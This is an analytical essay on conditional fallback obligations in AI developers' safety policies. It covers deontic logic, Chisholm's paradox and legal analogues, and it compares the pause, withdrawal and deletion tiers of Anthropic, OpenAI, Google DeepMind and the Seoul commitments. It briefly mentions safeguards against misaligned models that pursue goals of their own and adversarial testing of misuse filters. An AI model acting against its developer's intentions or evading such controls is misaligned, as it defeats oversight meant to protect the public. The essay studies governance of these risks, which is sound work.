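# Conditional fallback obligations in AI developers' safety commitments

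## What is a conditional fallback obligation?

A conditional fallback obligation is a duty that applies when someone has not done what they were originally supposed to do. For example, a library requires borrowers to return books by the due date and to pay a fine if they don't. Many contracts and statutes contain such duties, as does much of everyday morality, which requires people to keep their promises and to apologise if they break them. AI developers began to include these duties in their published safety policies in late 2023. They promise to have some protection in place before a model becomes dangerous, and to delay or stop if the protection is missing.

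A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model, and can often undo the restrictions the developer trained into it. Deployment means putting the model into use, with customers or inside the company. A capability evaluation is a test of what the model can do. These tests are usually indirect. Nobody can run a trial in which novices build and release a biological weapon with a model's help, so evaluators ask the model biology questions or give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or protecting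 the weights from theft.

Suppose a developer publishes this (invented) promise:

> If an evaluation finds that one of our models could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, we will protect its weights to security standard S before continuing training. If we can't, we will stop training until we can. We may set this promise aside if a rival with weaker protection is close to building a more capable model. Our board may change this policy and will publish any change.

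The evaluation's finding triggers the primary obligation, which is to protect the weights to standard S. Stopping training is the fallback tier, which is triggered if the weights fall short of S. A longer policy might have several tiers, such as restricting who may use the model before stopping work on it altogether. "Until we can" is the end condition. The sentence about rivals is a release clause, because it frees the developer from the duty, and the last sentence is an amendment clause.

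The promise resembles one that Holden Karnofsky works through in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Karnofsky calls the general form an if-then commitment: once a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays if it needs more time. The fallback in that example is stricter than the one above, because a developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not deploy such a model or even store it. Karnofsky also suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival is about to pull ahead.

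### Three promises that look alike

The words "or else" are ambiguous. Suppose the finding comes, the weights fall short of S, and the developer stops training. The wording can be read to mean that the developer has kept its promise in full, or that it has broken the promise and then behaved properly. A promise with "unless" in it looks much like either of these.

"Protect the weights or stop training" offers alternatives, so a developer that does either has fully complied. Under "Protect the weights; if you fail, stop training", a developer that fails to protect the weights must stop training, but stopping does not undo the breach. Logicians call this duty to stop a contrary-to-duty obligation. "Protect the weights unless a rival is about to overtake you" contains an exception. Once a rival is that close, the developer no longer has a duty to protect the weights, so leaving them unprotected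 is not a breach.

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, distinguish the last two using rules for holiday cottages. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has broken no rule. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but broken the rule against fences, and still has to pay any fine for it.

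Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a compact notation for these promises. X stands for protecting the weights, Y stands for stopping training, and O(X) means "it ought to be that X". The promise with alternatives is O(X or Y). The contrary-to-duty promise is O(X) together with O(Y | not X), where the bar means "given that". The promise with an exception is O(X | not Z), with no duty to do X when the exception Z holds.

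In standard deontic logic, an obligation to do X, written O(X), implies O(X or Y) for any Y. This has an odd consequence known as Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. But O(X or Y) does not imply O(X), so O(X) is the stronger promise. A developer that changes "we will protect the weights" to "we will protect the weights or pause" has therefore weakened its commitment, even though the new sentence is longer and sounds more careful.

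Some writers draw a less sharp line between breach and exception. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, and build a logic of what they call reparational obligation. Computer scientists who formalise rules so that software can check compliance have needed something similar. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), a breach followed by the required compensation counts as legal, though less than ideal. Prakken and Sergot's inland owner is a good argument against letting the second duty cancel the first as a matter of logic. But a rule-maker can still decide that making amends remedies the breach, and the compliance literature sets out some of the choices involved. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) includes duties that stay in force after their deadline, so that a supplier who answers a complaint late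 owes both the answer and the penalty. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) describes an ordered list of duties in which each takes effect only when the party has violated all the earlier ones. A safety policy with several fallback tiers is a list of this kind, but its drafters seldom state whether complying with a lower tier remedies the breach of a higher one.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The notation O(Y | not X) looks fussy. One might expect O and an ordinary "if" to be enough. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they are not, with four sentences about a man whom later writers call Jones:

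1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. Any good translation into logic should keep both features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes what happens in the standard system, where "it ought to be that X" means that X is true in every ideal world, one where everyone does everything they should.

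The natural translation is O(go), O(go → tell), not go → O(not tell), and not go. The arrow means "if", and A → B is true whenever A is false or B is true. Sentence 1 means that Jones goes in every ideal world, and sentence 2 means that he tells in every ideal world where he goes. So he tells in every ideal world, which gives O(tell). Sentences 3 and 4 together give O(not tell). The standard system does not allow a thing to be both obligatory and forbidden, so these four harmless sentences produce a contradiction.

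One repair is to rewrite sentence 3 in the style of sentence 2, as O(not go → not tell). This removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from sentence 1 and adds nothing. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any claim about what he does in ideal worlds where he stays at home is trivially true. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he stays at home, he burns down the neighbours' house. Rewriting sentence 2 in the style of sentence 3, as go → O(tell), also fails, because the sentence then follows from the fact that he does not go.

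The developer's promise has the same problem. Suppose the developer has also told its customers that training will continue on schedule once the weights are secure. Four statements are then true: the developer ought to secure the weights; it ought to be that if it secures them, it continues training; if it does not secure them, it ought not to continue training; and it has not secured them. In the standard system, these statements together imply both a duty to continue training and a duty to stop.

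This happens because the system has only two grades of world, ideal and not ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after something has gone wrong, so the world is already less than ideal and stays that way even if the person then does the right thing. The logic needs a ranking of worlds. Bengt Hansson and David Lewis supplied one in the 1960s and 1970s by reading O(Y | not X) as "in the best of the worlds where X fails, Y is true". For the developer, the best world has protected weights, the next best has unprotected weights with training stopped, and the worst has unprotected weights with training still running.

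*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) illustrates the idea with a card game. Jones sees a queen and a two, and picks one card in each of two rounds. Picking the queen both times pays $500, the queen and then the two pays nothing, the two and then the queen pays $250, and the two both times pays $350. At the start, Jones should plan to pick the queen twice. But if he picks the two in round one, he should pick it again in round two. His first mistake changes what he should pick next from the queen to the two, and he still wins $150 less than he could have.

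Many logicians hold that the fallback becomes an unconditional duty only when the failure is settled, meaning that nobody can avoid it any more. The standard objection to applying the fallback as soon as the failure is a fact is James Forrester's 1984 example, in which you must not kill, but if you kill, you must kill gently. If the fact that someone is going to kill were enough, the killer would acquire a duty to kill gently while still able not to kill at all. Prakken and Sergot add that a rule-maker need not accept the agent's own view of what is settled. So a developer that could still meet S by hiring more security staff cannot close the primary obligation by announcing that it has chosen to pause instead.

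Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the puzzle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes five families of solutions. Many of the proposals still imply that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it, a result known as the pragmatic oddity. Saint Croix and Thomason think the puzzle has had no definitive answer since 1963 because it contains several problems, with no single solution. The ranking of worlds is the least disputed part, and it is enough for reading a safety policy.

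### The same forms in law

Lawyers had separate names for these promises long before logicians did. The French Civil Code, in the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, distinguishes alternative obligations from optional ones. Under an alternative obligation, the debtor (the party who owes the duty) owes two or more acts, and performing one of them is enough. The debtor chooses which, and the choice is final. If one act becomes impossible before the debtor has made a choice known, the debtor must perform another. Under an optional obligation, the debtor owes one particular act but may substitute a different one. If an event beyond the debtor's control makes the main act impossible, the whole obligation ends.

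The difference between the two matters if meeting S becomes impossible through no fault of the developer. Under an alternative obligation, a developer that had not yet announced its choice would then have to stop training, whereas under an optional obligation it would owe nothing and could continue training.

A penalty clause works like a contrary-to-duty obligation. The parties agree in advance on a sum that a party will pay if it fails to perform, and a French court may reduce the sum if it is manifestly excessive or raise it if it is derisory. The sum is a sanction for breach and does not make the breach permissible, since the creditor can generally still demand the original act unless it is impossible or its cost to an honest debtor is grossly disproportionate to the creditor's interest in it.

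English courts have had to sort clauses into the same two categories, because they will strike down an excessive penalty but will not rewrite a bad bargain. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption compare two contracts. The first obliges a party to do something and to pay a fixed sum if it does not. The second requires the same payment in the same event, but imposes no duty to do the thing. The payment in the first contract is a secondary obligation and may be a penalty, while in the second it is a "conditional primary obligation" and cannot be one. The judges concede that this can produce capricious results, but reply that courts classify a term by its substance rather than its label. An outsider reading a safety policy has to do the same, usually with less evidence.

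An exception is like what the French code calls a resolutory condition, a future uncertain event that destroys the obligation when it happens. As with any condition, the obligation is void if the condition depends on the debtor's will alone. A release clause about a rival's progress would probably pass that test, since the developer does not control its rivals. An amendment clause that lets the developer's own board rewrite the duty seems much less likely to pass, and the code ordinarily requires both sides to consent to changes in a contract.

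In the invented example of a developer's promise, every tier falls on the developer, but the second duty can also fall on someone other than the party that breached the first. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's main AI law, including duties to take corrective action after a breach. In one case, when a notified body (an organisation that assesses whether AI systems meet the law's requirements) is in breach, the new duty falls on the public authority that oversees it.

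Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, thought the distinction between breaking a contract and paying under it was mostly moral and had little legal substance. In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address, he proposed looking at law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size. On this view, the duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Holmes cited the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who held that a man who promises to grant a lease means to keep the choice between granting it and losing the damages. In the notation, Holmes drops O(X) and keeps O(Y | not X), which on its own is very hard to distinguish from O(X or Y). *Holmes's Path*, a later essay on the address, describes the bad man's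 contract as an option to perform or to pay.

The main reply to Holmes is that his account matches neither what judges believe they are doing when they hear contract cases nor what the parties think they have agreed to. *The Price of Breach* (2014) makes this point. Holmes claimed only to be describing the duty, but it is odd for a description to leave out what everyone involved takes the duty to be. Some legal rules also fit his account badly. American courts make third parties pay for inducing someone to break a contract, a point that McChesney (1999) presses against economists who regard some breaches as efficient. If breaking the contract were one of two permitted choices, it would be hard to see what was wrong with recommending it. Those economists have answers, though McChesney calls them second-best. Holmes also made an exception for cases where a court orders the act itself and jails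 whoever refuses. This exception is a large one, because an order to perform is an ordinary remedy in French law.

Holmes's account is most convincing where money is the only consequence. If no court will enforce a voluntary safety policy, there is no court action to predict, and the bad man sees no duty at all. Critics can then appeal only to the inside view, that the developer said it would do a certain thing. That complaint has force only if the developer promised to do that thing, rather than to choose between it and something else.

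### What the developer in the example could be blamed for

Suppose the evaluation triggers the promise in March, when the weights fall short of S. What counts as a breach depends on the reading.

| Reading of the promise | Meets S | Misses S, stops training | Misses S, keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect or stop | Kept | Kept | One breach |
| Protect; if you fail, stop | Kept | One breach | Two breaches |
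| Protect unless a rival is close, and one is | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The readings differ in the middle column. Suppose the developer stops training in March, reaches S in August and then resumes. If it promised alternatives, it kept its promise during those five months, though an outsider can still criticize the promise as too weak or the security team as too small. If stopping was a contrary-to-duty obligation, the outsider can fairly ask why the developer had not reached S by March and who was responsible. The developer may be right that it handled the failure correctly, but it still failed to reach S on time.

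The weights still exist in April, during the pause, and someone may steal them. Under the alternatives reading, the developer has met its obligation by stopping, so a theft breaks no promise. Under the contrary-to-duty reading, the developer still has a duty to protect them, most clearly if that duty outlasts its deadline, so a theft makes an existing breach worse. Karnofsky's ban on even storing the model closes the gap left by a promise only to stop training.

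Under the release clause, whether the developer has broken its word depends on facts about the rival. An outsider who finds the developer still training in April with unprotected weights has to show that the clause did not apply, either because no rival was really that close or because the rival's protection was no weaker. Most of the evidence for either will be inside the two companies. If the board had amended the policy in February, the outsider could criticise only the amendment.

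Taken literally, the invented promise is probably a promise of alternatives, and would be even without the words "or else stop training". Promising to protect the weights "before training goes further" rules out only further training with unprotected weights, so a developer that stops training has kept the promise. Karnofsky's general formula works the same way, since the purpose of the delay is to have the safeguards ready in time. A developer that wanted its pause to count as an admission of lateness would have to promise safeguards by a certain date or event, for example that the weights will meet S by the time any of its models reaches the dangerous capability.

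## What have AI developers promised to do if safeguards are not ready?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first promise to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Sixteen companies signed a much shorter one in Seoul eight months later. The developers' own policies differ mainly in what they require between a worrying test result and a finished safeguard. Anthropic's 2025 policy had separate fallback duties for products, stored model weights and training. OpenAI's 2025 policy bars the release of a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, and requires OpenAI to halt development only at the highest danger level. Developers have since replaced several of these texts.

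### Origins in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions from laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began at ASL-1, for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that Anthropic had chosen as early signs of self-replication.

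Because a thief could take the weights, Anthropic promised to have containment measures in place before training an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures before releasing one. If its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling here means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic presented the pause as a consequence of the safety levels, so it can keep its promise either by having the measures ready or by pausing.

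Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have as much reason to pause if it had not defined those tests as if its security measures were not ready.

Holden Karnofsky had worked that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the general idea. His October essay *We're Not Ready* (2023) explains why he backed conditional pauses although he would have preferred an unconditional one. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop all general improvement of AI, including work on algorithms and on the chips used for large training runs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

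Karnofsky doubted that campaigning for such a pause would achieve it. He thought it might lead to a partial pause instead, and he was unsure whether that would help. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but not restrict chips or algorithms, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Badly designed rules might leave only the least cautious people in the field.

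A conditional pause could win support from people who disagree about the danger. Karnofsky had in mind people who find the risks far-fetched, expect safeguards to arrive in time, or care more about keeping the United States ahead. They can all accept that a company should stop under certain conditions and argue about adding more later. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he added that people who think the dangerous capability will arrive soon would expect such a promise to lead to real safeguards, while people who think it will arrive late or never would expect the promise to require little more than some testing. He also thought that good regulation would be very hard to design, and that company policies would give regulators a first attempt to learn from.

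One reader of the 2023 essay objected that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. If so, Karnofsky may have given up on the larger coalition too early, though support in surveys does not guarantee a law. Other readers argued over whether Anthropic's policy made clear when the company would pause, for how long, and what would let it resume. For ASL-3, the policy stated what would trigger a pause and said it would last until Anthropic had the listed measures in place, but it specified neither a trigger nor an end for ASL-4. Karnofsky worried that governments would treat company policies as sufficient, and wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

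In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and state what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Further organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments.

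Many companies have signed this commitment, but it specifies little. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The text does not define the extreme case, and it leaves companies to decide in their own frameworks what to do between ordinary operation and a complete stop. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

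### Anthropic's fallback tiers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out the tiers in the most detail. It took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a rewrite that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic ran the full set of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard after either six months of accumulated improvements in technique or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The chief executive and the Responsible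 Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed two sets of safeguards:

- The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required protection against persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic had to show, by having testers attack the system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently.
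- The ASL-3 Security Standard required protection of the weights against most thieves, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to meet the Security Standard and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

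If Anthropic had tested a model already on sale, could not rule out the weapons threshold, and had met neither standard, its first option was to use interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "may approve" substitutes that are faster or simpler than the full standard but give the same level of assurance. For a product, these might include blocking some answers, passing questions on one subject to a weaker model, or making the automated monitoring more sensitive. For the weights, one example was to store them on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers.

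Anthropic promised stronger restrictions if interim measures could not adequately control the risk. It would withdraw the product and offer a model below the threshold instead, and could bring the stronger model back once it met the Deployment Standard. If the failure was in security, it would delete the weights, which would be irreversible. Anthropic added that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

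Anthropic also promised not to train any model at least as capable as the one that needed protection until it had met the Security Standard and established that this was sufficient. It would compare the models' effective compute during pretraining, the first main stage of training, and pause if the new model's matched or exceeded the other's.

As worded, this pause applied from the start, alongside interim measures and withdrawal, rather than only after they had failed. Interim storage could save the existing model from deletion, but Anthropic could not train an equal or stronger one until it met the Security Standard itself. According to a footnote, the Deployment Standard did not restrict training. A company with well-guarded weights but weak protection against misuse could therefore have kept building more capable models under this policy, as long as it either kept them off the market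 or found adequate interim measures.

The policy was less exact about how safe the interim period had to be. Its general promise was to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels". Interim measures had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the full standard, which sounds stricter, but the stronger restrictions applied only if Anthropic could not "adequately mitigate risk", which sounds looser. A measure that fell slightly short of the full standard might therefore meet the looser wording but not the stricter wording. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, who also approved the interim measures.

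Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models "unless" it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. On that description, a company that used effective interim measures or withdrew the product would not be in breach. Anthropic had a separate procedure for reports of noncompliance, but the wording does not treat late safeguards as a reason to use it. The policy also contained no schedule, so an outsider who complained that the ASL-3 work was late could not cite a missed deadline.

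Anthropic wrote all of these tiers for ASL-3. It expected to need ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet described, for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It promised only to identify the necessary safeguards before training or deploying such a model.

### How the promise changed between versions 1.0 and 2.2

A company can weaken a duty to pause without changing its wording, by redefining the trigger or the safeguard it depends on. Anthropic changed both between 2023 and 2025, and its version history (Anthropic, 2026) gives the dates.

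Version 2.0, released in October 2024, turned the self-replication trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger higher safety standards, because Anthropic no longer believed these abilities warranted ASL-3. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over good ones. It dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin in computing power between the tests and the danger, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. By this version, Anthropic had also promised to reduce interim risk if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately.

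In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Unfinished rules for ASL-4 were therefore no longer a reason to hold back an ASL-3 model. Version 2.2 narrowed the Security Standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to get past the misuse filters than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal them.

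Other changes tightened the rules. In 2023 Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance. From version 2.0 it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so uncertainty counted against release. Version 2.1 added a new weapons threshold. Anthropic's reasons for loosening other rules are mostly sensible individually, but several of the changes made a pause less likely, and the company approved all of them itself.

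### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

Each category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools could offer, to create a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,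 or completing the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention.

At High, the general rule is that OpenAI needs suitable security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. The detailed requirements vary:

- For biology, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
- For cybersecurity, it needs the same, and also safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company.
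- For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security controls.

Under its framework, OpenAI can continue developing a model at the High level as long as security is good enough. If the other safeguards are not ready, OpenAI does not deploy the model until they are. The framework has no further tiers for this case and no equivalent of Anthropic's duty to delete weights.

At OpenAI, an internal group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or different conditions of release. The group will "strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive or designee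 also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The framework thus requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but also lets a decision-maker accept "residual risks". These provisions are consistent if accepting a residual risk means agreeing that it is small enough. But if it means proceeding even though the Safety Advisory Group thinks the risk is too large, the chief executive or the board can decide how far to follow the rule.

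At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025, it had not yet decided what those safeguards would be. For all three categories, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The better reading of OpenAI's framework is that OpenAI must halt development until it has specified a standard for safeguards, and may then develop the model only with safeguards that meet it. Read alone, the word "specified" would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standard, before building any safeguards, but the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model. The text leaves unclear whether the halt covers only the model in question or every model of similar ability. OpenAI expected to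 update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, which suggests that it saw the halt as a placeholder.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, correctly points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. But OpenAI's placeholder requires a halt until the standard exists and does not allow interim measures instead, which is much better than letting work continue in the meantime. The placeholder became important in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

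The original framework of December 2023 had simpler rules, which Karnofsky quotes in his Carnegie Endowment primer. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after applying its safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the score was high or below. To lift the ban on further development, OpenAI therefore had to reduce the risk, and writing a specification would not have been enough. But OpenAI determined the score by rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. It later called this approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

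The 2025 revision also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break the safeguards. In version 2.2, a month later, Anthropic promised to run exercises for emergencies that included a pause in training, and to prepare internal stakeholders for a possible pause. Neither approach proves that a company would stop when required, but a company that has rehearsed a pause at least knows which training jobs to stop and who gives the order.

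### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and designed its tests to give warning before a model reached one. If a model failed the tests before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". It gave a more precise early-warning test as an example of such a protocol. The company aimed to keep models from reaching a critical level without suitable security, and not to release any model that had reached one until suitable safeguards were in place.

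Google DeepMind's 2024 framework made a weaker promise to stop than Anthropic and OpenAI had made by then. It let the company respond to a worrying test result by using a more precise test instead of stopping. That can be reasonable, since an early-warning test is meant to trigger early, and a more precise one may show that there is still room to continue. The framework also let the company choose the safeguards for each level case by case, so an outsider would have had trouble telling when they were "ready".

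Google DeepMind has since revised the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) defined the critical levels more precisely and described a fuller risk assessment, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

By signing the Seoul commitments, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each promised, at minimum, to publish a framework with thresholds, to have a process for models that reach them, and to refuse to develop or deploy models in the extreme case. Developers also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which capabilities to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. An explicit promise to stop is therefore common across the industry, at least for the extreme case. Detailed duties that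 apply before that point are less common, and the most detailed set, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, is no longer in force.

### The promises compared

The table sets out who promised what. "Officers" stands for Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

| Text | Trigger | Primary obligation | Fallback tier | End condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk reaches the company's own threshold | Keep risk below the threshold | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | None stated | The company |
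| Anthropic, version 1.0, 2023 (replaced) | Model would reach ASL-3 | Containment measures before training, deployment measures before release | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | Anthropic can comply with the ASL-3 measures | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 (replaced): products | Anthropic cannot show the model is below the weapons threshold | Deployment Standard | Interim measures, then withdrawal | Deployment Standard met | Officers |
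| Version 2.2: stored weights | Same, or the research threshold | Security Standard | Interim measures, then deletion | Security Standard met; none after deletion | Officers |
| Version 2.2: training | A new model matches one that needs the Security Standard | Security Standard | Pause training | Standard met and found sufficient | Officers |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 | Highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay development and deployment as needed | Argument made, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Officers |
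| OpenAI, 2025: High | Model reaches High | Security during development, other safeguards before deployment | Do not deploy | Risk sufficiently minimised | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; board may reverse |
| OpenAI, 2025: Critical | Model reaches Critical | Safeguards during development | Halt further development | Critical safeguards specified | Same |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (replaced) | Model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | Suitable safeguards before a critical level or release | Hold deployment or development, or add protocols | None stated | The company |

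In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "will" withdraw a product, delete weights or pause training, and that its officers "may" approve interim measures. For products and stored weights, interim measures came first, and Anthropic had to withdraw the product or delete the weights only if it decided that those measures were inadequate. The pause in training was the firmest of the three promises, because the policy gave nobody the power to approve a substitute for it.

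OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only "recommend", so a finding that the safeguards are inadequate does not by itself block a release. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it "would" put work on hold, which is closer to a plan than a promise. In its 2026 text, Anthropic uses "will" for delays only in certain competitive situations, and says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

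## How does a fallback change what a company will choose to do?

Holmes's bad man cares about a duty only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. A company that reasoned like him would weigh the burden of a safeguard against the consequences of going without it. Real companies also employ people who want the safeguard for its own sake, but the comparison is a good way to see how strong a fallback has to be if nobody acts from conscience.

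### A small model

Suppose a safeguard costs c. If the company misses it, the fallback takes effect with probability q and costs the company F. The probability is below 1 because outsiders may not notice the miss, or nobody may insist on the fallback. Missing the safeguard also damages the company's reputation, at a cost of r. On average, missing costs qF + r, so a company that only weighs costs installs the safeguard when

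c < qF + r

In this invented example, the safeguard costs $40 million, the reputational loss is $10 million, and the fallback takes effect 80 percent of the time.

| Fallback | F | Average cost of missing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an explanation | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 10 = 10.8 | Misses the safeguard |
| Use interim measures | 20 | 0.8 × 20 + 10 = 26 | Misses the safeguard |
| Halt until the safeguard is ready | 100 | 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 90 | Installs the safeguard |

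The halt costs the company 100, of which 60 is lost sales and 40 is for the safeguard, which it still has to build before it can restart. Any fallback that costs more than 37.5 would be enough, since (40 − 10) / 0.8 = 37.5.

Interim measures fail here because the company can keep them indefinitely instead of installing the full safeguard. If they are allowed only until the safeguard is ready, the company pays 20 for them and 40 for the safeguard. F is then 60 and failing to install the safeguard on time costs 58, so the company does better to install it on time. Whether the original duty continues after a breach is a question for logicians, but it also affects what a cost-minimising company will do. The continuing duty also needs a deadline, because a company that can postpone paying the 40 indefinitely will give that cost little weight.

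Costs also differ between companies. *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment‐Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012) models firms that face fines and inspections, and only those with high compliance costs evade the rules. In the example, a company whose safeguard cost 20 would install it even if the fallback were only interim measures. Companies are therefore most likely to choose a cheap fallback over the safeguards that are hardest to build, which probably include protecting model weights against a determined state.

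### If the company can rewrite the policy

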